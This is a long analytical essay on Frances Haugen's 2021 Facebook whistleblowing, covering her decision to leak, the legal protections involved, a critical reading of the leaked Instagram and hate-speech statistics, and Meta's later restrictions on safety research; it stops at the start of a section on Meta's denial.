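Haugen thought that whether the sacrifice was worth making depended on the company's leaders. She had learned during her MBA that large organisations have a lot of inertia, so their leaders must pick a group to go first, protect it, and show everyone else that this is the direction. Civic Integrity had been that group. Protection also affects what people attempt, since employees choose projects partly by their chance of success. Haugen told TIME that many safety measures that did not require judging which ideas were good or bad never won approval, because staff who had watched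 similar proposals fail did not try.

Her reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Integrity staff cannot change Facebook unless its leaders protect them.
2. By breaking up Civic Integrity, the leaders withdrew that protection.
3. More years of the same work would therefore exhaust more people without changing the company.
4. Leaving quietly would take a worker off the problem and tell the public nothing.
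5. Change therefore needed help from outside, and outsiders needed evidence.

The second step is the most open to dispute, because Facebook still had a large integrity organisation and one reorganisation cannot show what executives will fund in future. The third step is also too strong if it means that insiders could achieve nothing more. But her conclusion can hold without either claim in full, since it requires only that the documents would do more good outside the company than one more product manager would do inside it. Haugen's own work on misinformation had no accepted measure of success, so in her case the answer was fairly clear.

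She also had nowhere to take an urgent concern. She told the UK Parliament that when she later worked on counter-espionage, she saw things that worried her about national security but did not know how to escalate them. She had lost faith in her chain of command when Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity. She contrasted her position with that of an American bus driver, who in her example could call a number in the break room and report a danger to the transport department without relying on a manager to pass it on. The United States had no equivalent department for social media, and Haugen later proposed that Congress create one.

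### Who contacted whom

Horwitz wrote first, sending LinkedIn messages to dozens of Facebook employees as he looked for sources on how the company was handling the election. He told Stelter in *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for 'The Facebook Files'* that nobody answered for a month, and that he first heard from Haugen on the day the company disbanded her team. In the 2022 conversation, Haugen first said she had reached out to Horwitz that day, then later agreed that he had approached her. Both statements can be true if she was replying to a message he had sent weeks earlier.

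They met in early December on a hiking trail in Oakland, California, according to a *New York Times* column reprinted by Deccan Herald. She "auditioned" him for a while and chose him partly because he was less sensationalist than the alternatives. She had also read his reporting on Facebook in India, and says she would not have talked to him if he had not already shown concern for people in fragile countries.

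The date when a lawyer became involved is less certain. Quartz's *Frances Haugen knew it was time to blow the whistle at Facebook* reports that she contacted a whistleblowing non-profit in late 2020 and then started collecting files. AIWI's case study *Frances Haugen*, published by a group that supports whistleblowers, places her contact with a lawyer before her contact with the newspaper. But John Tye, the founder of Whistleblower Aid, said she approached him in the spring of 2021, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted as DT Next's *Whistle-blown*. A mutual connection had put them in touch, and she asked him for legal protection and a way to release the documents.

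Tye took the call himself, so his date deserves more weight than later summaries. Horwitz also recalls that most of the legal preparation came after Haugen had finished gathering the material. If they are right, Haugen talked to a reporter for months and collected at least some of the material before she had a lawyer, so legal protection cannot explain why she began.

### Staying in order to disclose

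TIME dates Haugen's decision to blow the whistle to December 2020. She told CBS News that "at some point in 2021" she realized she would have to work systematically and get out enough material that nobody could question it. She probably decided to act in December and worked out how much to take the following year.

Haugen almost abandoned the project at several points. She had a demanding new job alongside former FBI agents and worried that someone was watching her devices. She credits Horwitz with reminding her why she had started. He could not tell her he wanted her to do a particular thing, because the *Journal* would have considered that improper, but he acknowledged pushing her.

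Haugen collected research reports, presentations and policy proposals from the company's internal forum. Many were by integrity colleagues she admired, including people who had left in frustration. Most were not her own work, and some concerned products she had never worked on. She had studied the Cold War at college and thought of the collection as an archive. She told Horwitz that much of what historians know about how the Soviet Union functioned came from one academic who copied its records in the few years when they were open.

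Because she stayed, Haugen was also still at Facebook during the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In Cadwalladr (2026), *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'*, she says she could document the episode from inside the company because she came forward about nine months later. Her collection includes angry messages that employees posted on an internal board after the attack. If she had resigned in protest when Facebook broke up her team, she would not have had access to them.

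In March 2021 Haugen moved to Puerto Rico, partly because the cold worsened the nerve pain from her earlier illness. Facebook's human resources department then told her that employees could not work remotely from a US territory. She had about a month to return or resign, and she chose to resign. Horwitz flew out and stayed longer than he had planned while she worked through the remaining questions. She told Cadwalladr that she got out probably at least half of her material in a couple of weeks. Her last day was in May, although a *Journal* article excerpted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green says that she resigned in April. A notice period would explain the difference.

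For about five months, then, Haugen no longer expected to change Facebook from within but stayed because she needed access to evidence that would show others what the company knew. Hirschman's choice between voice and exit does not describe this well, because she had given up on persuading managers but had not yet left. Her resignation was not a protest either, since she might have stayed longer without the rule on remote work. Her case is not a simple example of either staying or leaving, because she spent her last months at the company preparing for disclosure and would have had far less to disclose if she had left when she lost faith.

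Her circumstances helped make this course possible. She had lived with her parents for six months during the pandemic and could talk through her doubts with them, especially her mother, an Episcopal priest. She had also made money from cryptocurrency, and Whistleblower Aid paid many of the remaining costs. Tye said in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that the organisation had spent well over $250,000 on the case, including on lawyers, security, media coaches and a team to redact the documents.

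Even so, Haugen thought the process came very close to disaster. She told Horwitz that she had not known how to compare lawyers, and that Whistleblower Aid, which she associated with national security cases, may not have been the right fit. She received media training only five days before filming *60 Minutes*. She said the programme published letters from her SEC complaints without her permission. She also said that people modelled their own disclosures on hers, and that she felt rather guilty about it.

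### Harm to the public as a misstatement to investors

Tye first advised Haugen to file with the SEC. She hesitated because she did not want to be adversarial toward Facebook. He argued that filing would legally protect her from retaliation and that the SEC was among the agencies most likely to act on what she had.

The SEC does not regulate the effects of social media on teenagers or elections. But publicly traded companies may not make false or misleading statements about material matters, meaning those important to investors' decisions. Each complaint therefore paired Facebook's public statements with internal research that appeared to contradict them, and argued that the difference was material.

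The complaint about teenagers, for example, began with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that he did not believe the company's platform harmed children, according to Just Security. Haugen's lawyers contrasted this with Instagram research in which some teenage girls reported that the app made their problems worse. They gave three reasons why investors would care: parents and teenagers who learned the truth might use the apps less, which would reduce advertising revenue; some investors would refuse on ethical grounds to own the shares; and others would fear stricter regulation.

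The last of these reasons makes the theory very broad, because almost any serious harm could lead to regulation once the public learned of it. Seven of the eight complaints applied the theory to matters such as ethnic violence, human trafficking and special treatment for prominent accounts. The other was closer to an ordinary securities complaint, alleging that Facebook had misled investors and advertisers about its number of users, partly by failing to adjust properly for people with several accounts.

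A complaint of this kind depends on concealment. If Facebook had told investors that its ranking spread divisive posts and that it did not intend to change it, the harm would have been the same but the legal case much weaker. The lawyers also had to show that the company's statements were false or misleading, which could be difficult even when its internal figures looked very different. In the complaint about hate speech, they contrasted Facebook's claim to have found over 90 per cent proactively with an internal estimate that it removed as little as 3 to 5 per cent. Haugen explained to the UK Parliament that the first figure was the share of removed posts that software had caught, while the second was the share of all hate speech that Facebook took down. Both could be accurate, so the lawyers had to argue that the first would mislead investors.

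### What the law protected

Two federal laws applied: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. *Don't Forget to Tip the Tipster* (Schepis, 2025) quotes Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. Someone who speaks only to a journalist does not qualify. As courts then read the act, someone who had raised concerns only inside the company did not qualify either. Government Accountability Project's *Whistleblowers Risk Everything* urged Congress to close that gap. Haugen repeatedly warned managers about understaffing, but she would not have qualified under Dodd-Frank until she filed with the SEC.

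Her legal position was strongest for what she gave the government. Tye said that federal law prevented any employer from stopping her communications with the SEC or Congress, and that her confidentiality agreement with Facebook stated this. There was some doubt because the laws mainly concern retaliation at work, such as dismissal or demotion, and she had already left. Tye expected courts to extend the laws to former employees, as they had done under similar statutes. Lawyers quoted in the article excerpted by Epstein Becker Green thought it was not entirely clear that the protection for talking to Congress covered former employees.

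She had much less legal protection for the documents she gave to the *Journal*. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, a 2011 case about two Boeing auditors who spoke to a newspaper, Judge Silverman of the Ninth Circuit held that the main whistleblower clause of Sarbanes-Oxley covers disclosures to federal agencies, Congress and an employee's supervisors. He added, "Leaks to the media are not protected." The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for a region that includes California, where Facebook has its headquarters.

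Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that the court left open whether another clause covers contact with the press. David Colapinto, a partner at the firm, told Arbel for *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen?* (2021) that Congress had modelled Sarbanes-Oxley on older environmental and nuclear-safety laws, under which the US labour secretary had protected whistleblowers who talked to reporters. No court had decided whether Dodd-Frank protects contact with the press.

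Speaking to the press first could also cost a whistleblower money. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, but only if the person came forward voluntarily. Schepis describes cases in which the agency read a news story, contacted the source and then refused an award because the source had not come forward first. Haugen had been talking to Horwitz since December 2020, and her lawyers filed the complaints in September 2021, the month the *Journal* began to publish. To remain eligible for any award, she had to go to the SEC before it contacted her.

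People around Haugen warned she would go to prison, citing Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner. Horwitz thought the comparison was wrong because those three had leaked government secrets and Haugen had no security clearance. The likelier danger was an expensive lawsuit. Lisa Banks, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told Arbel that Facebook could accuse Haugen of breaking her non-disclosure agreement, leaking trade secrets or defaming the company.

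Facebook left open the possibility of suing Haugen. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, promised senators that the company would never retaliate against someone for speaking to Congress, but her promise did not cover speaking to a newspaper. Bickert called the documents "stolen" and would not say whether Facebook would sue. Banks thought a lawsuit would be a disaster for the company's reputation, whatever its legal merits. Facebook never sued, so no court has ruled on whether Haugen was entitled to give the documents to the press.

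## Autumn 2021: what the documents showed and how strong the evidence is

*The Wall Street Journal* opened its series, the Facebook Files, in September 2021 with an article on prominent users who were exempt from Facebook's rules. On 14 September, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described the company's unpublished research on teenagers. Facebook responded before Haugen's name was public. Its head of research published a rebuttal on 26 September, and three days later the company gave Congress two of the research presentations and released them with its own notes on the slides. It also paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram.

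Haugen gave a television interview on 3 October and testified before the Senate on 5 October. A consortium of 17 US news organisations then reviewed redacted copies of the documents that Congress had received, and began publishing on 22 October. This allowed editors at many outlets to judge the material themselves instead of relying on the *Journal*'s selection.

Counts of Haugen's complaints to the SEC differ because the sources were written at different times. Her lawyers had filed eight by early October 2021, when CBS News published the letters, which it had obtained from a congressional source. Popovich (2022), in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*, reports two more in February 2022, on misinformation about climate change and Covid, bringing the total to ten. The complaint of 22 October 2021 described in Common Dreams (2021) came from a different whistleblower.

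### Instagram and teenage girls

Most of the percentages people quoted about Instagram came from two internal presentations. For the *Teen Mental Health Deep Dive* of October 2019, researchers held focus groups with 40 teenagers who already struggled with body image, low mood or similar problems. They also surveyed 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenage Instagram users. They asked those surveyed, "In the past month, have you felt or experienced any of the following?" and listed 12 feelings, including loneliness and wanting to kill oneself. They then asked those who had ticked at least one feeling whether any of the feelings they ticked had started on Instagram. In its notes on the presentation, Facebook adds that it surveyed only accounts with an up-to-date email address, so the sample was not random.

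The November 2019 presentation came from another survey, of users aged 13 and over in six countries. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, each person said whether they had experienced each of six randomly chosen problems anywhere in the past 30 days. Those who reported at least one answered further questions about one of their problems, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact.

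| Figure | Who it describes | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| One in three girls say Instagram makes body image issues worse | Girls who reported a body image problem | Fewer than 150 girls answered |
| 13.5% of girls say it makes thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse | Girls who reported such thoughts | Fewer than 200 people of all ages answered |
| 17% of girls say it makes eating issues worse | Girls who reported eating issues | Not stated |
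| 6% of US and 13% of UK teenagers trace suicidal thoughts to Instagram | A subset of teenagers who reported problems | 16 gave this answer, of 2,605 surveyed |
| "Teens blame Instagram" for anxiety and depression | Members of focus groups | 40 took part |

*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) gives the full split behind the first figure. Among girls who said they struggled with body image, 22 per cent thought Instagram made them feel better about it and 45.5 per cent saw no difference, which leaves about a third who thought it made them feel worse. The group had fewer than 150 girls, so that third is fewer than 50. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points.

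Wells and colleagues said that the slide concerned girls "who experience the issues", but others dropped that restriction. According to the filing quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, 13.5 per cent of "teen girls on Instagram" thought the platform made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. Raychoudhury reports that among girls who struggled with such thoughts, 38 per cent said Instagram made things better and 49 per cent saw no impact. The remaining 13 per cent is almost certainly the complaint's figure, so the lawyers seem to have applied a result for girls who struggled with these thoughts to all teen girls on Instagram.

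The figures of 6 and 13 per cent have a similar problem. The *Journal* described them as shares of the teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts. But according to Facebook's notes, the slide also left out anyone who said none of their problems had started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the estimates. Facebook put the share of all respondents at about 1 per cent, but 16 out of 2,605 is 0.6 per cent.

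The researchers had also described the focus groups' complaints about anxiety and depression as "unprompted", which is doubtful because the discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. On *60 Minutes* Haugen cited research on a cycle in which girls look at material about eating disorders, become more depressed and use the app more. Facebook's notes describe a negative feedback loop in the October 2019 presentation as a hypothesis from interviews and focus groups.

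### What such surveys can establish

Facebook's main objection was that the research recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram and did not measure its effects. Independent scholars agreed. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescence, told NPR (*Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens*, 2021) that most teenagers say yes if asked whether their phones harm them, partly because adults and the media keep telling them so. An earlier study she co-wrote compared technology use with measures of well-being in 2,100 young adolescents and found almost no connection, apart from a small increase in behaviour problems.

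Vicky Rideout, who researches young people's use of media, had asked a nationally representative sample how social media made them feel when they were depressed, stressed or anxious. Forty-three per cent said it usually made them feel better, and 17 per cent said it usually made them feel worse. She also found that social media had a larger effect, both good and bad, on a small group of severely depressed teenagers. A study of averages could miss harm to such a small group, so Odgers's result does not rule it out.

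Facebook was less careful with the findings that suited it. Raychoudhury emphasised that on 11 of 12 issues, girls who struggled were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt, and she wrote that the research "demonstrated" that many teenagers feel the app helps them. These answers came from the same small, self-selected groups as the body-image figure, so they are no better as evidence that Instagram helps girls than that figure is as evidence that it harms them.

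Facebook's trial of hidden like counts, called Project Daisy, is another reason for caution, because what teenagers said was hurting them did not predict what would help. In focus groups, they had said that the counts made them anxious, but hiding the counts did not change overall well-being.

The criticism of small samples does not apply to all the research. Wells and colleagues also mention 2021 surveys of tens of thousands of people, which Facebook's researchers had matched with data on how long users spent on Instagram and what they saw there. This is much better evidence, although it still could not separate cause from effect without an experiment. Facebook released only the two presentations from 2019, which made its own research easier to dismiss.

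The *Journal*'s defenders could accept nearly all of this and reply that the issue was what the company knew. Jean Twenge, a psychologist whose own work finds that social media harms some children, compared Facebook with a tobacco company that should have been more truthful about lung cancer. Rideout called the comparison "a useless distraction" because the evidence was much weaker and social media also does some good. She is right about the science, but a company can also mislead people about uncertain findings by publicly describing the reassuring ones and withholding the rest.

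In January 2020, Instagram staff briefed Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who had been warning about teenagers and social media for years. He said nobody suggested that the company had internal research showing a problem. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen found that connecting with people through social apps can have mental-health benefits. That August, two senators asked Facebook for its internal studies. Facebook sent a six-page reply that included none of them. It said there was no consensus about how much screen time is too much, and that it kept its research confidential to encourage frank discussion.

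The point about frankness has some merit, because researchers may write more cautiously if they expect a senator to read every slide. But it does not explain why Facebook could not have given the senators a summary. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the *Journal* he was proud of the research and that the company should find a way to share overviews of what it was learning.

### Special treatment for prominent accounts

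Facebook had repeatedly said that its rules applied to everyone. Its cross-check programme, which staff called XCheck, was meant to give posts from listed accounts extra review. According to an internal report quoted in the SEC complaint, the company reviewed less than 10 per cent of this content, so some people could break the rules "without any consequences". Just Security describes a prominent user who posted intimate images without consent. The post drew 56 million views before Facebook removed it.

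Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential internal review from 2019. The reviewers called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." This is better evidence than the Instagram surveys, because the reviewers only had to compare Facebook's public promises with its practice, both of which they could examine, and did not have to infer causes.

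CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* quotes a December 2020 memo about political influence. A researcher wrote that in several cases senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, made the final decision on prominent posts. The researcher also claimed that in early 2020 Facebook removed the "repeat offender" label from some popular conservative commentators because its policy and public relations teams feared a backlash.

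Facebook defended cross-check as protection against wrongly removing posts, which is reasonable given the scale of its moderation. Meta told the Oversight Board, which it funds to review its content decisions, that it made about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules each day. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, that would mean about a million mistakes a day, so a second check on a head of state's post may well be sensible. But this defence covers only the decision to have a second check, and Facebook was not carrying out most of those checks. In December 2022 the Board concluded that the programme appeared "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights, according to Engadget's report on the decision.

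### Weak protection outside English

About two-thirds of Facebook's 2.8 billion users spoke a language other than English. The company relied heavily on classifiers, programs that estimate whether a post breaks a rule. A classifier that works in one language may be useless in another. In a document quoted by CBS News, staff wrote that Facebook had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers for some of the anti-Muslim material they had found in India, so much of it was "never flagged or actioned". One researcher estimated that the company caught less than 1 per cent of hate speech in Afghanistan.

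Haugen told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook said it supported 50 languages but gave most of them a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English had. She added, as a guess, that British users might be less protected than Americans because their English is different.

Facebook's own staff could check whether the classifiers were missing, and the company's reply to CBS News did not dispute that they were. Facebook said it had invested heavily in safety and that the whole industry would already have solved these problems if research had found an exact solution. Even without an exact solution, software trained on Hindi would find more hate speech in Hindi than no software.

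It is harder to say how much violence the gaps caused. Haugen told the committee that events in Myanmar and Ethiopia were "the opening chapters" of worse to come, but this was a prediction rather than a finding from the documents. Facebook had already admitted in 2018, in a written statement by a policy manager, that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite offline violence in Myanmar.

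Another set of documents concerned people who recruited and sold domestic workers. In October 2019 Facebook's investigators wrote that traffickers used its services to recruit workers, arrange their trade and exploit them. Apple had threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its App Store over the problem. According to Just Security's summary of the complaint, Facebook had known about such material before Apple's threat, and staff later said the company was "under-enforcing" against abuse they had confirmed.

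### How 97 per cent and 4 per cent can both be true

The complaint about hate speech set two different fractions side by side:

proactive rate = removed posts that software found first ÷ all removed posts

removal rate = removed posts ÷ all hateful posts

Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40 of them. Software finds 39 of those 40, and a user reports the other. The proactive rate is 39 ÷ 40, or 97.5 per cent, but the removal rate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 per cent. The real figures were close to these. Facebook reported a proactive rate of over 97 per cent in 2021, while the internal estimate put the removal rate at "as little as 3-5%".

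The proactive rate can also rise while Facebook removes less. Suppose it had previously removed 60 of the 1,000 posts, 39 found by software and 21 reported by users, for a rate of 65 per cent. If it then stopped dealing with most complaints and removed only one of the reported posts, the rate would rise to 97.5 per cent even though a third fewer posts came down.

Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. According to the *Journal*'s reporting, excerpted on Slashdot, in 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The company's proactive rate was 23.6 per cent when it first published the figure. Better software surely accounts for much of the later rise, but the rate alone cannot show how much.

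The internal estimates are not precise either. Nobody can count all the hateful posts on Facebook, so any removal rate depends on an estimate of the total, and "as little as" suggests the low end of a range. The complaint also quotes an estimate of about 2 per cent. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* describes a 2019 assessment which found that the posts the software removed had accounted for 2 per cent of the views of hate speech. This is not the same as 2 per cent of hateful posts, because a few posts may attract most of the views.

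Haugen's lawyers went too far in saying that Facebook's statements were false. Zuckerberg had told the Senate in October 2020 that the company proactively identified about 94 per cent of the hate speech "we ended up taking down", which describes the proactive rate correctly. Giansiracusa (2021), in *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem*, criticised the complaint on this point but argued that Facebook had still deceived the public by advertising an irrelevant number. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which assesses technology companies' policies, likewise called the two claims "not technically contradictory" but part of a habit of leaving things out, which is a fairer criticism than the complaint's.

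Facebook's best answer was that removal is the wrong thing to measure. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, conceded that "our proactive rate doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, the share of all views that go to hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in nine months to 0.05 per cent, or five views in 10,000. Facebook can lower prevalence without removing a post by showing it to fewer people. It has good reason to do this when its software is unsure, because automatic removal would also remove posts by people condemning hate speech or describing their own experience of it.

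Prevalence is a more useful measure than the proactive rate, but it is an average. At 0.05 per cent, someone who sees 100 posts a day would come across hate speech about once every 20 days. Few users match that average. Giansiracusa pointed out that hate speech is concentrated in particular communities, whose members may see it constantly. Haugen made the same point to the British committee. She also doubted the figure itself because, she said, Facebook's software was bad at detecting hate speech. That objection is weaker if the figure comes from people, rather than software, judging a random sample of views.

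### Facebook's case against Haugen and her documents

Facebook also questioned whether Haugen was in a position to know what she claimed. After the Senate hearing, Lena Pietsch, a company spokeswoman, said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a meeting with the most senior executives. According to Fortune (2021), Pietsch added that Haugen had testified more than six times that she had not worked on the subject under discussion.

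These facts limit what Haugen can say about why executives made their decisions, but they don't weaken the documents as evidence, since other people wrote most of them. The same limits apply less to Brian Boland, who had been much closer to senior decisions. He had spent more than a decade at Facebook, most recently overseeing market and product strategy, and had left in 2020 over concerns about polarisation. After reading some of the documents for CBS News, he said they matched his experience that the company chose growth when it conflicted with safety. Like Haugen, he was a critic who had left the company, so he is not a neutral witness.

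Facebook called the documents a "curated selection". Haugen did choose them, and integrity researchers had the job of looking for problems, so the collection is not a balanced picture of the company. Raychoudhury explained that the Instagram slides deliberately emphasised the worst results because the team wanted to learn what to improve. A biased selection can still contain accurate documents. Only Facebook could have published what Haugen left out. Its annotated slides show how useful that could be, since outsiders learned only from them that the suicide figures were based on 16 people.

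Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice-president for policy and public affairs, told staff in a memo quoted by Fortune (2021) that the evidence did not support the idea that social media was "the primary cause" of polarisation. Like Stone's remark about long-standing partisan divisions, this did not answer the researchers' narrower claim about ranking by meaningful social interactions (MSI). CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report* reports the company's further argument that polarisation was falling in some countries where people were using Facebook more. That is good evidence that Facebook is not a sufficient cause of polarisation, but it does not show that the ranking had no effect.

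Facebook also denied having a motive. Zuckerberg wrote, in the same note to staff that called Haugen's argument illogical, that the company's moral, business and product incentives all pointed the other way, according to WFTV's *Facebook’s Mark Zuckerberg denies whistleblower claims, addresses outage*. Advertisers do dislike appearing next to hate speech, but they can object only to what they see, and a ranking system can draw engagement from many mildly hostile arguments that no advertiser would complain about.

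### Knowledge, harm and motive

The documents are strongest as evidence of what people at Facebook knew. Staff had found that cross-check broke public promises, that some languages lacked basic protection and that the company removed only a small share of hate speech. In at least some cases, such findings also reached the company's leaders. Wells and colleagues report that senior executives had reviewed the Instagram research and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it.

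Zuckerberg may not have believed the research he received, however. Haidt recalled Zuckerberg telling him, in conversations that began in 2019, that the published studies on teenagers and on polarisation were contradictory and did not clearly point to harm. If Zuckerberg sincerely thought so, he may have regarded the internal surveys as weak evidence too, which would have given him an honest reason to doubt that Instagram harmed teenagers. But he would still have known that his researchers saw a problem and that the public had not heard about it.

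The evidence of harm is stronger on some subjects than on others. Someone is plainly hurt when intimate images stay up because of who posted them, or when a trafficker finds a victim through Facebook, even if the documents cannot show how often either happened. On teenagers' mental health, the published slides show that some girls felt worse and blamed Instagram. Haugen told the Senate in her opening statement that the documents proved Facebook's profit-making machine was "generating self-harm and self-hate". They did not prove that, and the claim was easy for the company to attack.

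Motive is the hardest to establish because few of the documents record why an executive made a decision. One complaint asserts that Facebook avoided or withdrew safety measures because they reduced growth, but the passage Snopes quotes is the lawyers' argument, not an internal record. According to Just Security, Facebook's own teams projected that abandoning MSI would cut misinformation by 30 to 50 per cent, and the company declined to abandon it. The company may have refused out of greed, but it may also have doubted the projection or believed that users valued what MSI gave them. The 2020 memo recording Zuckerberg's condition that a change must not materially reduce MSI is much stronger evidence, though it concerns a single proposal.

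Other documents point to motives besides profit. Staff wrote that communications and policy teams often blocked changes that could "harm powerful political actors". *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper on the leaked youth research, finds that Facebook intended hidden like counts both to reduce teenagers' stress and to improve its own reputation. A former Instagram researcher told the *Journal* that their team was "standing directly between people and their bonuses", which suggests that colleagues could resist a finding without being ordered to. Haugen gave a similar explanation on *60 Minutes*. "No one at Facebook is malevolent," she said, "but the incentives are misaligned."

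## 2021 to 2026: what happened to safety work inside the company afterwards

Many of the researchers whose work Haugen disclosed stayed at the company. Executives now had to consider how refusing a safety proposal would look in a newspaper, which gave those researchers some extra leverage. But the company had a new reason to control what they studied, wrote down and shared with colleagues.

### Concessions in the first year

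On 27 September 2021, 13 days after *The Wall Street Journal*'s article on teenage girls, Instagram paused its planned version for children, though Adam Mosseri still defended the idea. In May, 44 attorneys general had asked the company to abandon the plan, but Facebook had continued with it through the summer, so the article probably prompted the pause.

In October 2021 the *Journal* reported that Facebook had slowed the launch of new products for "reputational reviews", in which staff considered how critics might attack a product and whether it could harm children. The reviews were clearly a response to the disclosures. They gave safety staff a chance to object, but were mainly about what outsiders would think.

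The new settings for teenagers had more mixed causes. Instagram introduced Take a Break, an optional reminder to stop scrolling, the day before Mosseri testified to the Senate in December 2021. It added parental supervision tools in 2022 and Teen Accounts, which applied stricter settings to teenagers by default, in 2024. But Instagram had already begun making new accounts for under-16s private in July 2021, before the *Journal*'s series, and by 2024 dozens of states were suing Meta. Few families used the supervision tools. In a letter to Zuckerberg published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), ten senators cited a survey in which 2 per cent of parents had turned on Instagram's controls.

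In 2023, Haugen thought things had improved for about a year and then worsened. By June 2026 she was even more pessimistic. Her interview in Pascual (2026) was headlined *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*.

### Layoffs and the retreat from moderation

Meta cut safety staff in the two years after Haugen's 2021 disclosures. In September 2022 it closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in products before launch. That November it laid off 11,000 people, or 13 per cent of its workforce, and in March 2023 it announced 10,000 more job cuts. CNBC reported that the 2023 cuts included at least 16 people from Instagram's well-being group and more than 100 jobs in trust, integrity and responsibility.

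Zuckerberg said he had hired too many people during the pandemic because he expected the surge in online business to last. The scale of the layoffs supports his explanation, since punishing researchers for a leak would not have required cutting 21,000 jobs. Twitter's example may have made the decision easier. Elon Musk had dismissed about half of Twitter's staff days before Meta's first round, and Zuckerberg said in a 2023 interview that Musk's cuts were probably good for the industry because other executives had been shy about making similar ones. He was talking about leaner companies in general, so his remark does not show that he copied Musk's cuts to safety teams. Nothing in this record ties the layoffs to Haugen, but people doing safety work lost their jobs despite the attention she had brought to it.

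Meta's changes in January 2025 were openly political. Joel Kaplan, who had objected to the Sparing Sharing proposal in 2017, was now the company's head of global affairs. Thirteen days before Donald Trump was due to take office, Kaplan announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as Musk's platform, now called X, already did. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, limited most automatic enforcement to severe violations and started recommending more political content again. Zuckerberg said that the recent elections felt like a cultural tipping point towards prioritizing speech.

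Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten posts Meta removed might not have broken its rules. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, so that would be a lot of legitimate speech, and his argument about mistakes deserves serious consideration. But a high error rate could equally justify better software or more reviewers. The choice to enforce less fits the politics of the time and Kaplan's earlier objections. Neither he nor Zuckerberg blamed the leaks.

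### New rules for research

The disclosures had a much more direct effect on access to research. In October 2021 Facebook told staff it was making some internal discussion groups on safety and elections private, citing leaks. Haugen had been able to read Instagram's research without ever working on Instagram. After the change, an employee in her position would have found much less.

According to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, the company introduced new rules on what researchers could study six weeks after Haugen's leak, covering topics such as politics, children, gender, race and harassment. The company suggested that researchers bring in lawyers, whose confidential advice is normally protected from opponents in court. Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* reports that it also told researchers to "be mindful"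 of how they framed studies and to avoid terms such as "illegal".

These details come from documents that current and former Meta researchers gave to Congress. The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025) made their allegations public that September. The whistleblowers, eventually six in all, worked with Whistleblower Aid, which had represented Haugen. The senators' letter describes a "Social Issues Protocol" under which Meta required extra review of research on topics such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and trafficking.

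Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist who researched safety at Meta from 2018 to 2024, gives the fullest account of how this worked, in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025). Each researcher on a sensitive subject had an assigned lawyer, who had to approve their plans, data and reports. In his answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he says lawyers told him that some data would be "risky" for Meta to have. They also told him how to word reports and which colleagues could read them.

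Sattizahn moved to virtual reality in early 2022. In his first studies, 44 per cent of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. The most common complaint was rudeness, at 39 per cent, but 14 per cent reported physical sexual advances. Harm in virtual reality caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. He says Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it did not want the data. It also told him to describe the problem as industry-wide.

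Sattizahn says his team learned from interviews in Germany that adults were demanding sex acts and nude photographs from underage children using Meta's headsets. He says the company ordered him to erase the evidence. He also objected when Meta decided to let people on phones and computers join its virtual world, Horizon Worlds, without first studying how to keep children safe there. He says managers told him they were going ahead to "boost user engagement".

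Cayce Savage, who led Meta's research on young people's experience of virtual reality, testified alongside Sattizahn in September 2025 and described similar pressure. According to BOOM's *Meta Put VR Profits Over Kids' Safety, Former Researchers Tell US Congress*, she said Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing and made her feel that persisting would risk her job. Savage left in 2023. Sattizahn stayed until April 2024, when Meta dismissed him after disputes with his superiors over the limits on research, according to heise's *VR risks for children*.

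### Meta's denial

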